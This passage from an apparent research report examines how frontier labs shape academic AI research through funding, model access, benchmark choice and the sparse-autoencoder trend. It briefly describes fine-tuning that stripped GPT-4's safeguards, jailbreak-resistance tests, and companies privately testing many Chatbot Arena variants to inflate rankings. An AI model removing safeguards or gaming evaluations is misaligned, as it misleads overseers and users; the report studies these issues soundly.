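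That is plausible, but a funding rate can't establish it. Computer scientists like mathematical definitions whoever funds them, and four famous universities are not representative of the rest.

Berman and colleagues interviewed academics in AI research networks in the United States, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to fit industry's interests. One, from the humanities or social sciences, described a practical choice to "shape a research agenda that could get funded", and said they would have been a more traditional scholar if they had freely pursued their own interests.

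The universities and national funders that encouraged ties with industry wanted "impact". In practice, this meant applied work with partners outside academia, and companies were an obvious choice. Some networks depended on such partnerships for their public funding. A government grant can therefore steer a researcher towards a company's interests even if the company pays nothing.

Others relabelled their work without changing it. One interviewee described humanities scholars "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because there was a little money in it, and another joked that people might decide their last ten years of work had been AI after all. Such relabelling would inflate any count of grants by keyword. Berman and colleagues recruited people from networks with "AI" in their branding, who are probably more used to promoting their work as AI research than most academics are.

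### What model access allows

Grants mostly pay for a researcher's time. She also needs a lab's permission to study its best model, and the type of access she gets limits the questions she can ask.

| What the lab provides | What an academic can study |
|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Errors, bias and scores on tests |
| The probability of each token | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy |
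| Fine-tuning (further training on the user's examples) | Whether new training adds abilities or removes safeguards |
| The model's parameters | What happens inside the model |
| The training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |

Labs usually sell the first kind of access to anyone and are more careful with the rest, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to prevent misuse. In 2023 OpenAI let a few academics fine-tune GPT-4 before the public could. One of them, Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, used this access with colleagues to show that fine-tuning could remove the model's safeguards. They could not have run that experiment on GPT-4 with prompts alone, so it depended on OpenAI's permission. The result was unflattering to OpenAI, which shows that access doesn't always lead to favorable research.

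Credits, which are free or prepaid use of a model over the internet, are a less visible influence. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) lists public grants from Flanders, the European Union and the NSF, but thanks OpenAI for credits that "enabled our experiments". The credits very likely cost far less than the salaries, but they gave the group a reason to study an OpenAI model rather than a rival's. The debate paper likewise thanks Thinking Machines, an AI company, for credits.

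When OpenAI announced its Alignment Project grant in 2026, it said labs are well placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and ideas that do not fit a lab's plans. The project's subjects include complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. This is reasonable advice for academics without access to frontier models, but OpenAI is one of the companies that control that access, so it is partly responsible for the constraint. If outsiders do move into theory, the lack of access will have steered them at least as much as the grants.

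### Would the research have happened anyway?

The case for this funding is that it pays for work nobody else would support. Safety research on future AI has no obvious customers, and a professor whose application fails may have no other way to pay a student. The researchers who thanked OpenAI for enabling their experiments were presumably sincere. In Myers's data, targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, and that benefit may outweigh the extra cost of drawing people to a chosen subject.

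But a grant may fund work that would have happened anyway. The three theorists who won a Superalignment grant already had public funding and studied weak labels, so they might have written a similar paper without it. When a professor does move to a funded subject, she gives up other work, and there is no record of the papers she would have written instead.

The Alignment Project could provide a test of whether funding changes what academics study. The institute invited full applications for 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving about 40 that came close. If the unfunded teams do much the same research anyway, the grants mostly supported existing plans. If they drop the subject while the funded teams continue, the grants led to additional research. The group is small, and some teams will find other funders, but this comparison would be better evidence of what researchers would have done without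 the money than anything in papers' acknowledgements.

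## Who decides which benchmarks academics use?

Academics build many benchmarks, but frontier labs largely decide which become standard by reporting results on them when they launch a model. The labs' choices are easy to document because launch posts are public. It is harder to show that a launch post led an academic to choose a benchmark, since the benchmark may also be free, convenient and familiar to reviewers.

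Benchmarks influenced academics before frontier AI labs existed. Some older interviewees in a study by Gururaja and colleagues remembered when DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave language researchers "patient money" with no deliverables, and people judged a system by whether its demonstration amazed them. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA later had the authority and money to make shared tests the norm.

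### How a test becomes standard

A successful benchmark tends to go through this cycle:

1. Someone builds a test that current models do badly on, which leaves room to show progress.
2. A lab reports its score in a launch post, and rivals report theirs so that people can compare.
3. Reviewers start to expect academics to report results on the same test.
4. Academics adjust their methods to score well on it.
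5. Scores saturate, meaning that the best models get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.
6. Labs stop reporting it and move to something harder.

Launch posts and leaderboards document what the labs do. The claim that reviewers and academics follow the labs rests more on testimony. For example, one person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues complained that reviewers no longer excuse academics from matching Google's results. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes benchmarks as a way to coordinate researchers around shared problems. It adds that progress on a benchmark is a form of social capital, which motivates researchers and helps others evaluate them.

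Labs also supply most of the scores for frontier models themselves, and independent checks arrive weeks or months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Until then, an academic who wants to compare her method with the newest model has to either use the tests the lab chose or pay to run others.

### MMLU, from universities to launch posts and back

Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and six colleagues released MMLU in September 2020. It has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPT-3 answered 43.9% of them correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

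DeepMind used MMLU in 2022 to show that Chinchilla was better than Gopher. In March 2023 OpenAI put MMLU at the top of GPT-4's benchmark table, where GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

Several models now score above 90% on MMLU, and the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave it out, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). This is awkward for Indian developers because their models' strongest results are on MMLU and a mathematics test that the labs have also dropped. The paper points out that a lab may omit a test because of cost or strategy, not only because scores are near the maximum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which tracks how often eight labs set new records, stops counting MMLU scores after the last record because later scores have no room to rise.

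Academics still use MMLU. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 500 MMLU questions on 21 models to measure their general knowledge. The old test is cheap to run, and it can still tell apart weaker models that a lab would never feature in a launch post.

No one seems to have published a count of academic papers using MMLU before and after GPT-4's launch. A useful count would show the share of language model papers that used MMLU alongside the shares for other tests of similar age.

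### HumanEval, SWE-bench and OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI built HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, and published it in July 2021 with Codex, a model that writes computer code. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first try, and GPT-4 solved 67% in 2023. That year, a team led from the University of Illinois found that some wrong answers passed the tests, and added about 80 times as many tests.

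Academics at Princeton and the University of Chicago released a harder coding test, SWE-bench, in October 2023. It gives a model a real bug report and the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects, then uses hidden tests to check whether the model has fixed the bug. At first, the best model fixed about 2% of the bugs.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety framework to track whether its models could work autonomously, but found that some tasks were close to impossible. One hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks, three per task, and threw out 68.3% of them. In August 2024, it worked with the academics who created SWE-bench to release 500 of the remaining tasks (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2%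 on the new one.

In its post, OpenAI wrote that the new version "supersedes" the original. The academics had agreed to the revision, but few university groups could have paid for three expert reviews of each of the 1,699 tasks. By funding the work, OpenAI improved the test and also gained a say in which version people used.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI told people to stop using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested, including Anthropic's and Google's, could recite the official fix or details of the problem for some tasks, evidently because the models had seen them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from the data company Scale AI.

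Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, 80.9%, so OpenAI was also abandoning a test on which it trailed. Still, OpenAI's evidence against the test is detailed and includes its own models' failings. The research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Later scores strengthen OpenAI's case. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97% by September 2026. By OpenAI's count, about 82 of the 500 tasks have serious flaws. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 that OpenAI considered extremely hard or impossible to pass fairly. Models may have become good at guessing what a badly written test requires, but memorised answers are a simpler explanation.

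*SLR-Eval* also has the best count of what labs report. It lists every public coding test reported in 39 model releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026.

| Benchmark | Who built it | Releases reporting it | Developers reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Stanford University and the Laude Institute | 34 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | 20 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Academics, then OpenAI | 16 | 5 |
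| HumanEval | OpenAI | 1 | 1 |

All six developers reported SWE-bench Pro at least once. This fits OpenAI's recommendation to use it, although the count does not separate releases before the recommendation from those after. The most popular test came from outside the labs, and HumanEval had almost disappeared even though OpenAI, the most famous lab, had built it.

The *SLR-Eval* team, most of whom are at the University of Toronto and other Canadian institutions, made this count to justify a new benchmark, which is the best evidence here that labs influence academics. They found that 24 of the 26 coding tests in the releases assume that the task description is correct and complete. They chose this gap by looking at what labs report, rather than at what other academics use. Their own test asks a model to find flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux, and the best model scores 0.447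 out of 1.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checks benchmarks for errors. The researchers selected benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent release reports and added a sample of new ones from NeurIPS. Labs' choice of which benchmarks to report therefore helps determine which ones researchers check for faults.

### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

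Anthropic reported scores on the index when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

This is the second step of the cycle, and the score makes the lab reporting it look good. It is too early to say whether academics will use the index, because a paper started after the launch could hardly have come out yet. The work involved may put them off, since the index needs people to inspect each project, whereas HumanEval runs in minutes and is graded automatically. If academics adopt the index anyway in 2027, that would be better evidence of the labs' influence than the spread of a quick, automated test like HumanEval.

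### Few suppliers and fewer selectors

Even without the labs, a few institutions would have a lot of influence over which benchmarks researchers use. Koch and colleagues examined the datasets used in AI papers from 2015 to 2020 (a sample of 43,140, according to Koch's 2023 summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*). They found that researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Across the field, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

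Those institutions included universities as well as companies, and the period ended before ChatGPT was released. A test can spread without a frontier lab's approval. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that academics built, became the standard test in computer vision without a launch post.

Labs probably have the most influence over which benchmarks academics use when many good ones compete. Academics build far more benchmarks than anyone can use. When a lab reports results on one, that benchmark gains publicity and scores from the best models to compare against, and rival labs have a reason to respond. Labs also speed up a benchmark's retirement, because their models are usually the first to saturate it.

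Benchmarks can come from a small group of researchers. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika helped write both MMLU and, five years later, the Remote Labor Index. Researchers like them have some influence over the labs, because a lab that reports their test accepts their view of what is worth measuring.

### Do shared tests narrow research?

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analysis to argue that benchmarking helped make deep learning dominant. They credit benchmarking with major achievements but think it has also held back progress on explaining AI decisions, reducing ethical harms and saving energy.

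Koch and Peterson argue that tests measuring only accuracy favor deep learning, because more data and computing power can reliably raise a deep learning model's accuracy. Such tests give rival methods no credit for explaining their decisions better. In a passage quoted by *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson say that the safest choice for a scientist who needs a prestigious publication becomes "incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

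They partly blame narrow tests for the decline of several older methods after about 2014, including support vector machines, Bayesian networks and boosting. "Decline" seems too strong a word for boosting, which many people still prefer for data in tables because it often works better. Researchers may have left the other methods mostly because deep learning was more useful, which they would have noticed eventually however they evaluated methods.

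*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts benchmarking with peer review and citation, where agreement forms slowly and people can weigh several kinds of merit. That is an advantage, but slow agreement also protects established opinion, whereas a shared test lets an unpopular idea succeed before its opponents are persuaded. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma until it did strikingly well on ImageNet, a test everyone understood. Without ImageNet, he thinks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning.

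Kyunghyun Cho, also at New York University, is less impressed and says in the same collection that researchers could evaluate much better if they stopped "lazily" maximising their number of publications. *Position* (2026) goes further and proposes judging papers by their ideas instead of small gains on a leaderboard. It cites evidence that the choice of test set often determines which method wins. Ideas are harder to score than accuracy, though, and reviewers already disagree about half of the papers they accept.

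Shared tests have also worked better than theory predicted. "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Statisticians advised researchers to keep test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs online and competed on it for years.

Lab messaging could widen or narrow the range of benchmarks academics use. Launches in one year included 26 coding tests, and labs now replace tests quickly. But nearly all 26 measure the same skill, carrying out a given instruction correctly.

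### Private testing on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, which Berkeley students and their colleagues started in 2023, was supposed to be harder to game than a fixed test. Visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and reveal only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

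When a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be inflated even if all the versions are equally good. For example, if random error in each version's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

Companies also learn from the visitors' questions. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In the researchers' experiments, training on a modest amount of this data improved results on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, by up to 112%. A university group with one model has neither advantage. If it uses the ranking to choose which systems to study or compare with its own, its choice depends partly on how much practice each company had.

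### Safety scores that rise with ability

For safety research, a bad choice of test can make ordinary progress look like safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen. They first gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score from 12 general tests, including MMLU:

ability of a model = sum over all tests of (weight of the test × the model's standardised score)

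The weights are the ones that best capture how the models differ. The resulting score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two orders matched:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in ability and 2, 1, 3, 4 in safety, the squared rank differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly reversed rankings give −100%.

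The results varied enormously. In every row, a higher score on the test means a safer model.

| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
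| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests largely measure general ability. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and call it a safety improvement.

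The "around half" figure depends on which tests count as safety tests. The team included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its creators had designed it for research on supervising very capable AI. Most people treat it as an ability test, so its 77.7% correlation with general ability is unsurprising. But the team also criticized its own members' work, including ETHICS, a benchmark whose development Hendrycks had led.

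Newer models tend to get more safety training and more computing power, so a correlation among chat models cannot prove that ability alone raised the safety score. Ren and colleagues generally found similar results in models without chat training, where TruthfulQA's correlation was still 69.7%.

A test that correlates negatively with ability is not independent of it either. A model's ability predicts its WMDP score about as well as it predicts its QuALITY score. WMDP differs from QuALITY in the way that matters for safetywashing, because a lab cannot improve its WMDP score just by training a stronger model.

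The team blames some of the confusion on labs' public relations, on famous safety researchers, whose work gets a "safety" label by default, and on academics who use the label to win grants. It criticises Google DeepMind for presenting a high score on one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety result. BBQ's creators had included that part as a comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with models' ability.

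### What researchers have found since

Wang and colleagues ran four newer safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that the link between safety scores and ability can depend on how one calculates the score. In R-Judge, a model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The score's correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when it counted safe and unsafe records equally, but 0.16 when it counted only the safe records. Ren and colleagues had found a similar contrast in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common formula had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had 20.1%.

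A program that labels everything "unsafe" gets 0.690 on R-Judge's headline score, F1. It outscores five of the 21 models, although each of those five can tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

Safety tests also rank models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. Its high AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, since a model that tries a harmful task and fails still scores well. Wang and colleagues also warn that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but this pattern disappeared with 18 models (0.02).

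*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% test only for known risks with prepared prompts, and 79% mainly report pass or fail rates, which count a rude answer the same as a dangerous one. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. Academics have plenty of room to do something new, but a fixed set of prompts with a pass rate is easier to build and for others to adopt.

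### Which safety tests the labs report

No safety test has become standard in the way MMLU did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked whether seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had published results on nine ability tests and nine safety or responsibility tests. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible ability results but only 5 of the 63 possible safety or responsibility results, 3 of which were for Claude Opus 4.5.

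OpenAI and Anthropic do describe many internal safety tests in their reports, and the nine tests Stanford chose may leave out other outside tests that the labs use. But academics cannot easily compare their own results with those from tests that only one company can run.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a broader review, found the same imbalance in 100 model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model. Sections on technical details appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical sections often appeared in fewer than half.

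*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most of them independent. Developers wrote little about social effects, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Independent researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

Academics have not simply copied the labs' priorities, and the gaps in launch reports may have given some of them research topics. But academics cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows what data it used, what training cost and how it treated the workers who labelled the data. Developers said in interviews that they gave disclosing this information low priority unless it helped them win users or comply with a rule.

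## Did academics follow the labs into and out of sparse autoencoders?

Academics followed the labs into sparse autoencoders more clearly than they followed them out. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into readable pieces. Interest grew quickly after Anthropic promoted them in October 2023, although a team outside the labs had published much the same idea a few weeks earlier. In March 2025 Google DeepMind reported disappointing results and turned to other work, but academics were still publishing on the method in 2026.

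### How the method works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model much harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one idea. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The Anthropic team suspected "superposition", in which a network stores more ideas than it has neurons by giving each idea its own combination of neurons.

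An SAE tries to undo this. It rewrites the neurons' activity as a longer list of "features", only a few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the original activity from those features:

activity of feature i: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

rebuilt activity: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

- x is the neurons' activity.
- wᵢ and cᵢ are numbers the SAE learns for detecting feature i.
- dᵢ is the feature's direction, meaning the pattern across neurons that it stands for. It has length 1.
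- b is a learned baseline.

Training reduces a loss with two parts, an error for rebuilding the activity badly and a penalty for using features:

loss = sum of squared differences between x and x̂ + λ × sum of all fᵢ

A larger λ makes features more expensive, so the SAE uses fewer of them.

Suppose a model has two neurons with activity (3, 4), the baseline is zero and λ is 0.1. The SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

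| Active features | Rebuilt activity | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| First at 3, second at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The penalty favours a single feature that matches the whole pattern over two that each match part of it. It also makes the feature's activation slightly too low, because that minimises the loss. Researchers call this shrinkage and have tried to avoid it in several later designs.

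Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a small Transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activity, and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. Most of these seemed much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the team looked for a simple measure of success and found none satisfactory. A low loss shows that an SAE can rebuild the activity from a few features, but the model may not use those features.

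### Who published first

Sparse autoencoders are older than language models like GPT-3. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey published one version in 2013. The labs contributed the argument that these autoencoders could make a language model understandable.

Anthropic had suggested the general approach in *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. Bricken and colleagues write that outside researchers responded by investigating SAEs independently, which led to a paper by Cunningham and colleagues. That paper appeared as a preprint in September 2023 and later at ICLR. Its authors mostly worked outside both universities and frontier labs. They seem to have been following Anthropic's 2022 paper, and cannot have been following *Towards Monosemanticity*, because Anthropic did not post it on its website until 4 October. Hoagy Cunningham then joined Anthropic and helped write its next large study of SAEs.

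That study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out in May 2024. Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling at the time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic amplified this feature and let the public talk to the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" for about a day. It brought the bridge into almost every answer.

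OpenAI followed two weeks later with SAEs for GPT-4 that had up to 16 million features. Its researchers replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps a fixed number of the most active features. The authors included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its downloadable Gemma 2 models.

| Date | Publication | What outsiders could use |
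|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues' preprint | Code |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | A website for browsing features, and training advice |
| May 2024 | Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Another feature browser, and Golden Gate Claude for a day |
| June 2024 | OpenAI's SAE paper | Code, and trained SAEs for GPT-2 |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope | More than 400 trained SAEs |

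Alongside their exciting demonstrations, the labs published plenty of reasons for academics to be cautious about SAEs. In April 2024, Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs* reported work from Google DeepMind on steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to change what it writes. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, turning up a single "anger" feature produced angry text more effectively than an existing method. A similar attempt to make the model talk about weddings had mixed results, and hand-picked features did much worse than the existing method. Conmy and Nanda also wrote that they were unsure how useful SAEs would be for safety.

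### What DeepMind tested

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks absent from the training data.

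The simpler tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The researchers thought a detector using only a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

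Detectors that used a single SAE feature did much worse than the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. With around 20 features, a detector could match the probe on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted it would do better.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the Gemma Scope SAEs' reconstruction of the activity, it scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activity. It would put about 5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for the probe on the original activity.

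SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts just detected question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, so a detector could succeed without learning anything about harm. They fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, and they admit that this was slightly unfair to SAEs.

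A single task is weak evidence against a general method, and the team said this result alone would not have changed its direction. It also cited negative results from others. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, but did not think everyone should stop.

Some of those other results came earlier, from academics. In January 2025 a group led from Stanford published AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs at steering. A month later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, at MIT and Google DeepMind, released a broader study of detectors, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Simple methods did about as well as SAEs at finding accidental patterns and low-quality data, tasks at which SAEs had at first seemed good. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that they had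 "really wanted SAEs to win" and had repeatedly been fooled by promising results that disappeared when they compared SAEs with a stronger method.

So academics did not need Google DeepMind to tell them that SAEs had problems. But the MIT study was not fully independent of the lab. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, co-wrote both the study and the March report.

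DeepMind's opinion may still have mattered more to other researchers. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga wrote that DeepMind's statement seemed to be the turning point, though agarriga had not followed the excitement closely at its peak in 2024.

### Did the number of papers rise and fall?

The available paper counts show growth but not its cause. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, a publication database, for "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to explain how a network's parts produce its answers. It found 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Over the same period, papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" rose from 934 to 1,963, so the number of mechanistic interpretability papers for every 1,000 on explainable AI rose from about 3 to about 12.

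These figures cover all of mechanistic interpretability, not just SAEs, and they end before DeepMind's report. They must also be far too low. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey covering research up to October 2026, includes 138 studies of SAEs alone, mainly from 2024 onwards. Web of Science misses forum posts and many of the preprints and conference papers where this work appears.

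The survey cannot show the missing trend either. It started with 194 candidates and excluded those outside its scope, so its totals partly reflect that selection. It also dates each study by the version cited, which may have come out months after the first preprint.

ICLR would allow a much better test because it publishes all its submissions, including the ones it rejects, and its deadlines fall at convenient times:

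| Conference | Papers due | Latest lab publication by then |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | *Toy Models of Superposition* |
| ICLR 2025 | October 2024 | Gemma Scope |
| ICLR 2026 | September 2025 | DeepMind's negative results |

If academics followed the labs in and out, the share of submissions about SAEs should jump in the second year and fall in the third, or perhaps the fourth if researchers first finished projects they had begun. Nobody seems to have published these figures.

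Individual papers show that academics did not completely abandon SAEs after DeepMind's report. *SplInterp* (2025), about understanding SAEs and training them better, appeared two months after the report, so work on it had probably begun before then. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) followed in September. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, is stronger evidence because it was submitted about ten months after the report.

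That paper tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. This supports the worry that an SAE can reconstruct a model's activity well from the wrong features.

This paper is the kind of work Smith and colleagues had asked for. They wanted researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and more time understanding what SAEs get wrong. In a count of papers by topic, though, it would look like a sign that academics had ignored DeepMind. Academics may also have arrived at the question themselves, since the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said researchers routinely turn to studying a method's flaws.

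### Posts, tools, mentors and cost

The labs' posts made SAEs famous, but the method also took little compute to try. Few other subjects let a student repeat a lab's headline experiment with so little. The set of 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied needed an SAE with about 4.2 million weights. By the rule of six operations per weight per sample, training it on 8 billion samples takes about 2 × 10^17 operations. The university group with eight A100 chips from the earlier example could do that arithmetic in about three and a half minutes, and the arithmetic for the largest SAE in under two hours, not counting the time needed to collect the model's activity.

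SAEs for larger models take far more computing to train. Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much computing power to train Gemma Scope as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. That much computing would take the same group over two years. Because DeepMind gave the trained SAEs away, academics could study SAEs on a reasonably capable model without training their own. A blog post alone would very likely have attracted fewer academics.

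Other free tools arrived even earlier. According to the forum listing *sparse autoencoders saes*, Nanda posted an open replication of Anthropic's 2023 work 19 days after it came out. The same listing shows that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, launched on 25 March 2024, and that a tool for visualising features followed six days later. Both were available before Golden Gate Claude, the method's most famous demonstration, so some researchers were already putting effort into the method by then.

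Mentors probably mattered as much as tools. agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. Nanda has taken on many of them through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months in London. SAEs suit a 12-week project well because newcomers can start with free tools and get results quickly. The programme's list of research includes SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs.

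A student who works on SAEs because Nanda suggested it is following someone at a lab, but not necessarily the lab's messaging. If Nanda later suggests another subject, the student may switch without having read DeepMind's report. Relying on Nanda's suggestions also makes it difficult to treat her as an independent academic whose choices show what the field thinks. Nanda helped write both the Gemma Scope paper and the later criticism.

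In principle, researchers could learn more about the effect of messaging from DeepMind's retreat than from the labs' earlier enthusiasm. The labs' posts in 2023 and 2024 came with new evidence, free software and eager mentors, which could also have attracted academics. In 2025, DeepMind left Gemma Scope online and SAEs cost no more to train than before, so tools and cost could not explain a fall in the share of papers on SAEs. The likely causes would be the negative results, some of which academics had found themselves; DeepMind's opinion of those results; and mentors' changing interests.

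### The case for carrying on

Defenders of SAEs mostly accept the negative results but think people drew too strong a conclusion from them. agarriga calls SAEs the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, but admits they hadn't helped with agarriga's own research. Current SAEs account for only about 80% of the variation in a model's activity, but researchers can track the rest as a separate "error" term. If that term matters a lot for some behaviour, they know the SAE has missed something important.

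Heap and colleagues also found in 2025 that the usual method of having a language model describe SAE features gave similar results for trained and untrained networks. An untrained network has no concepts to find, so this looks damaging for SAEs. agarriga answers that the automatic descriptions may be at fault rather than the SAEs, and that better language models will write more specific ones. That is possible, but it would also mean that readable descriptions were never good evidence that SAEs worked.

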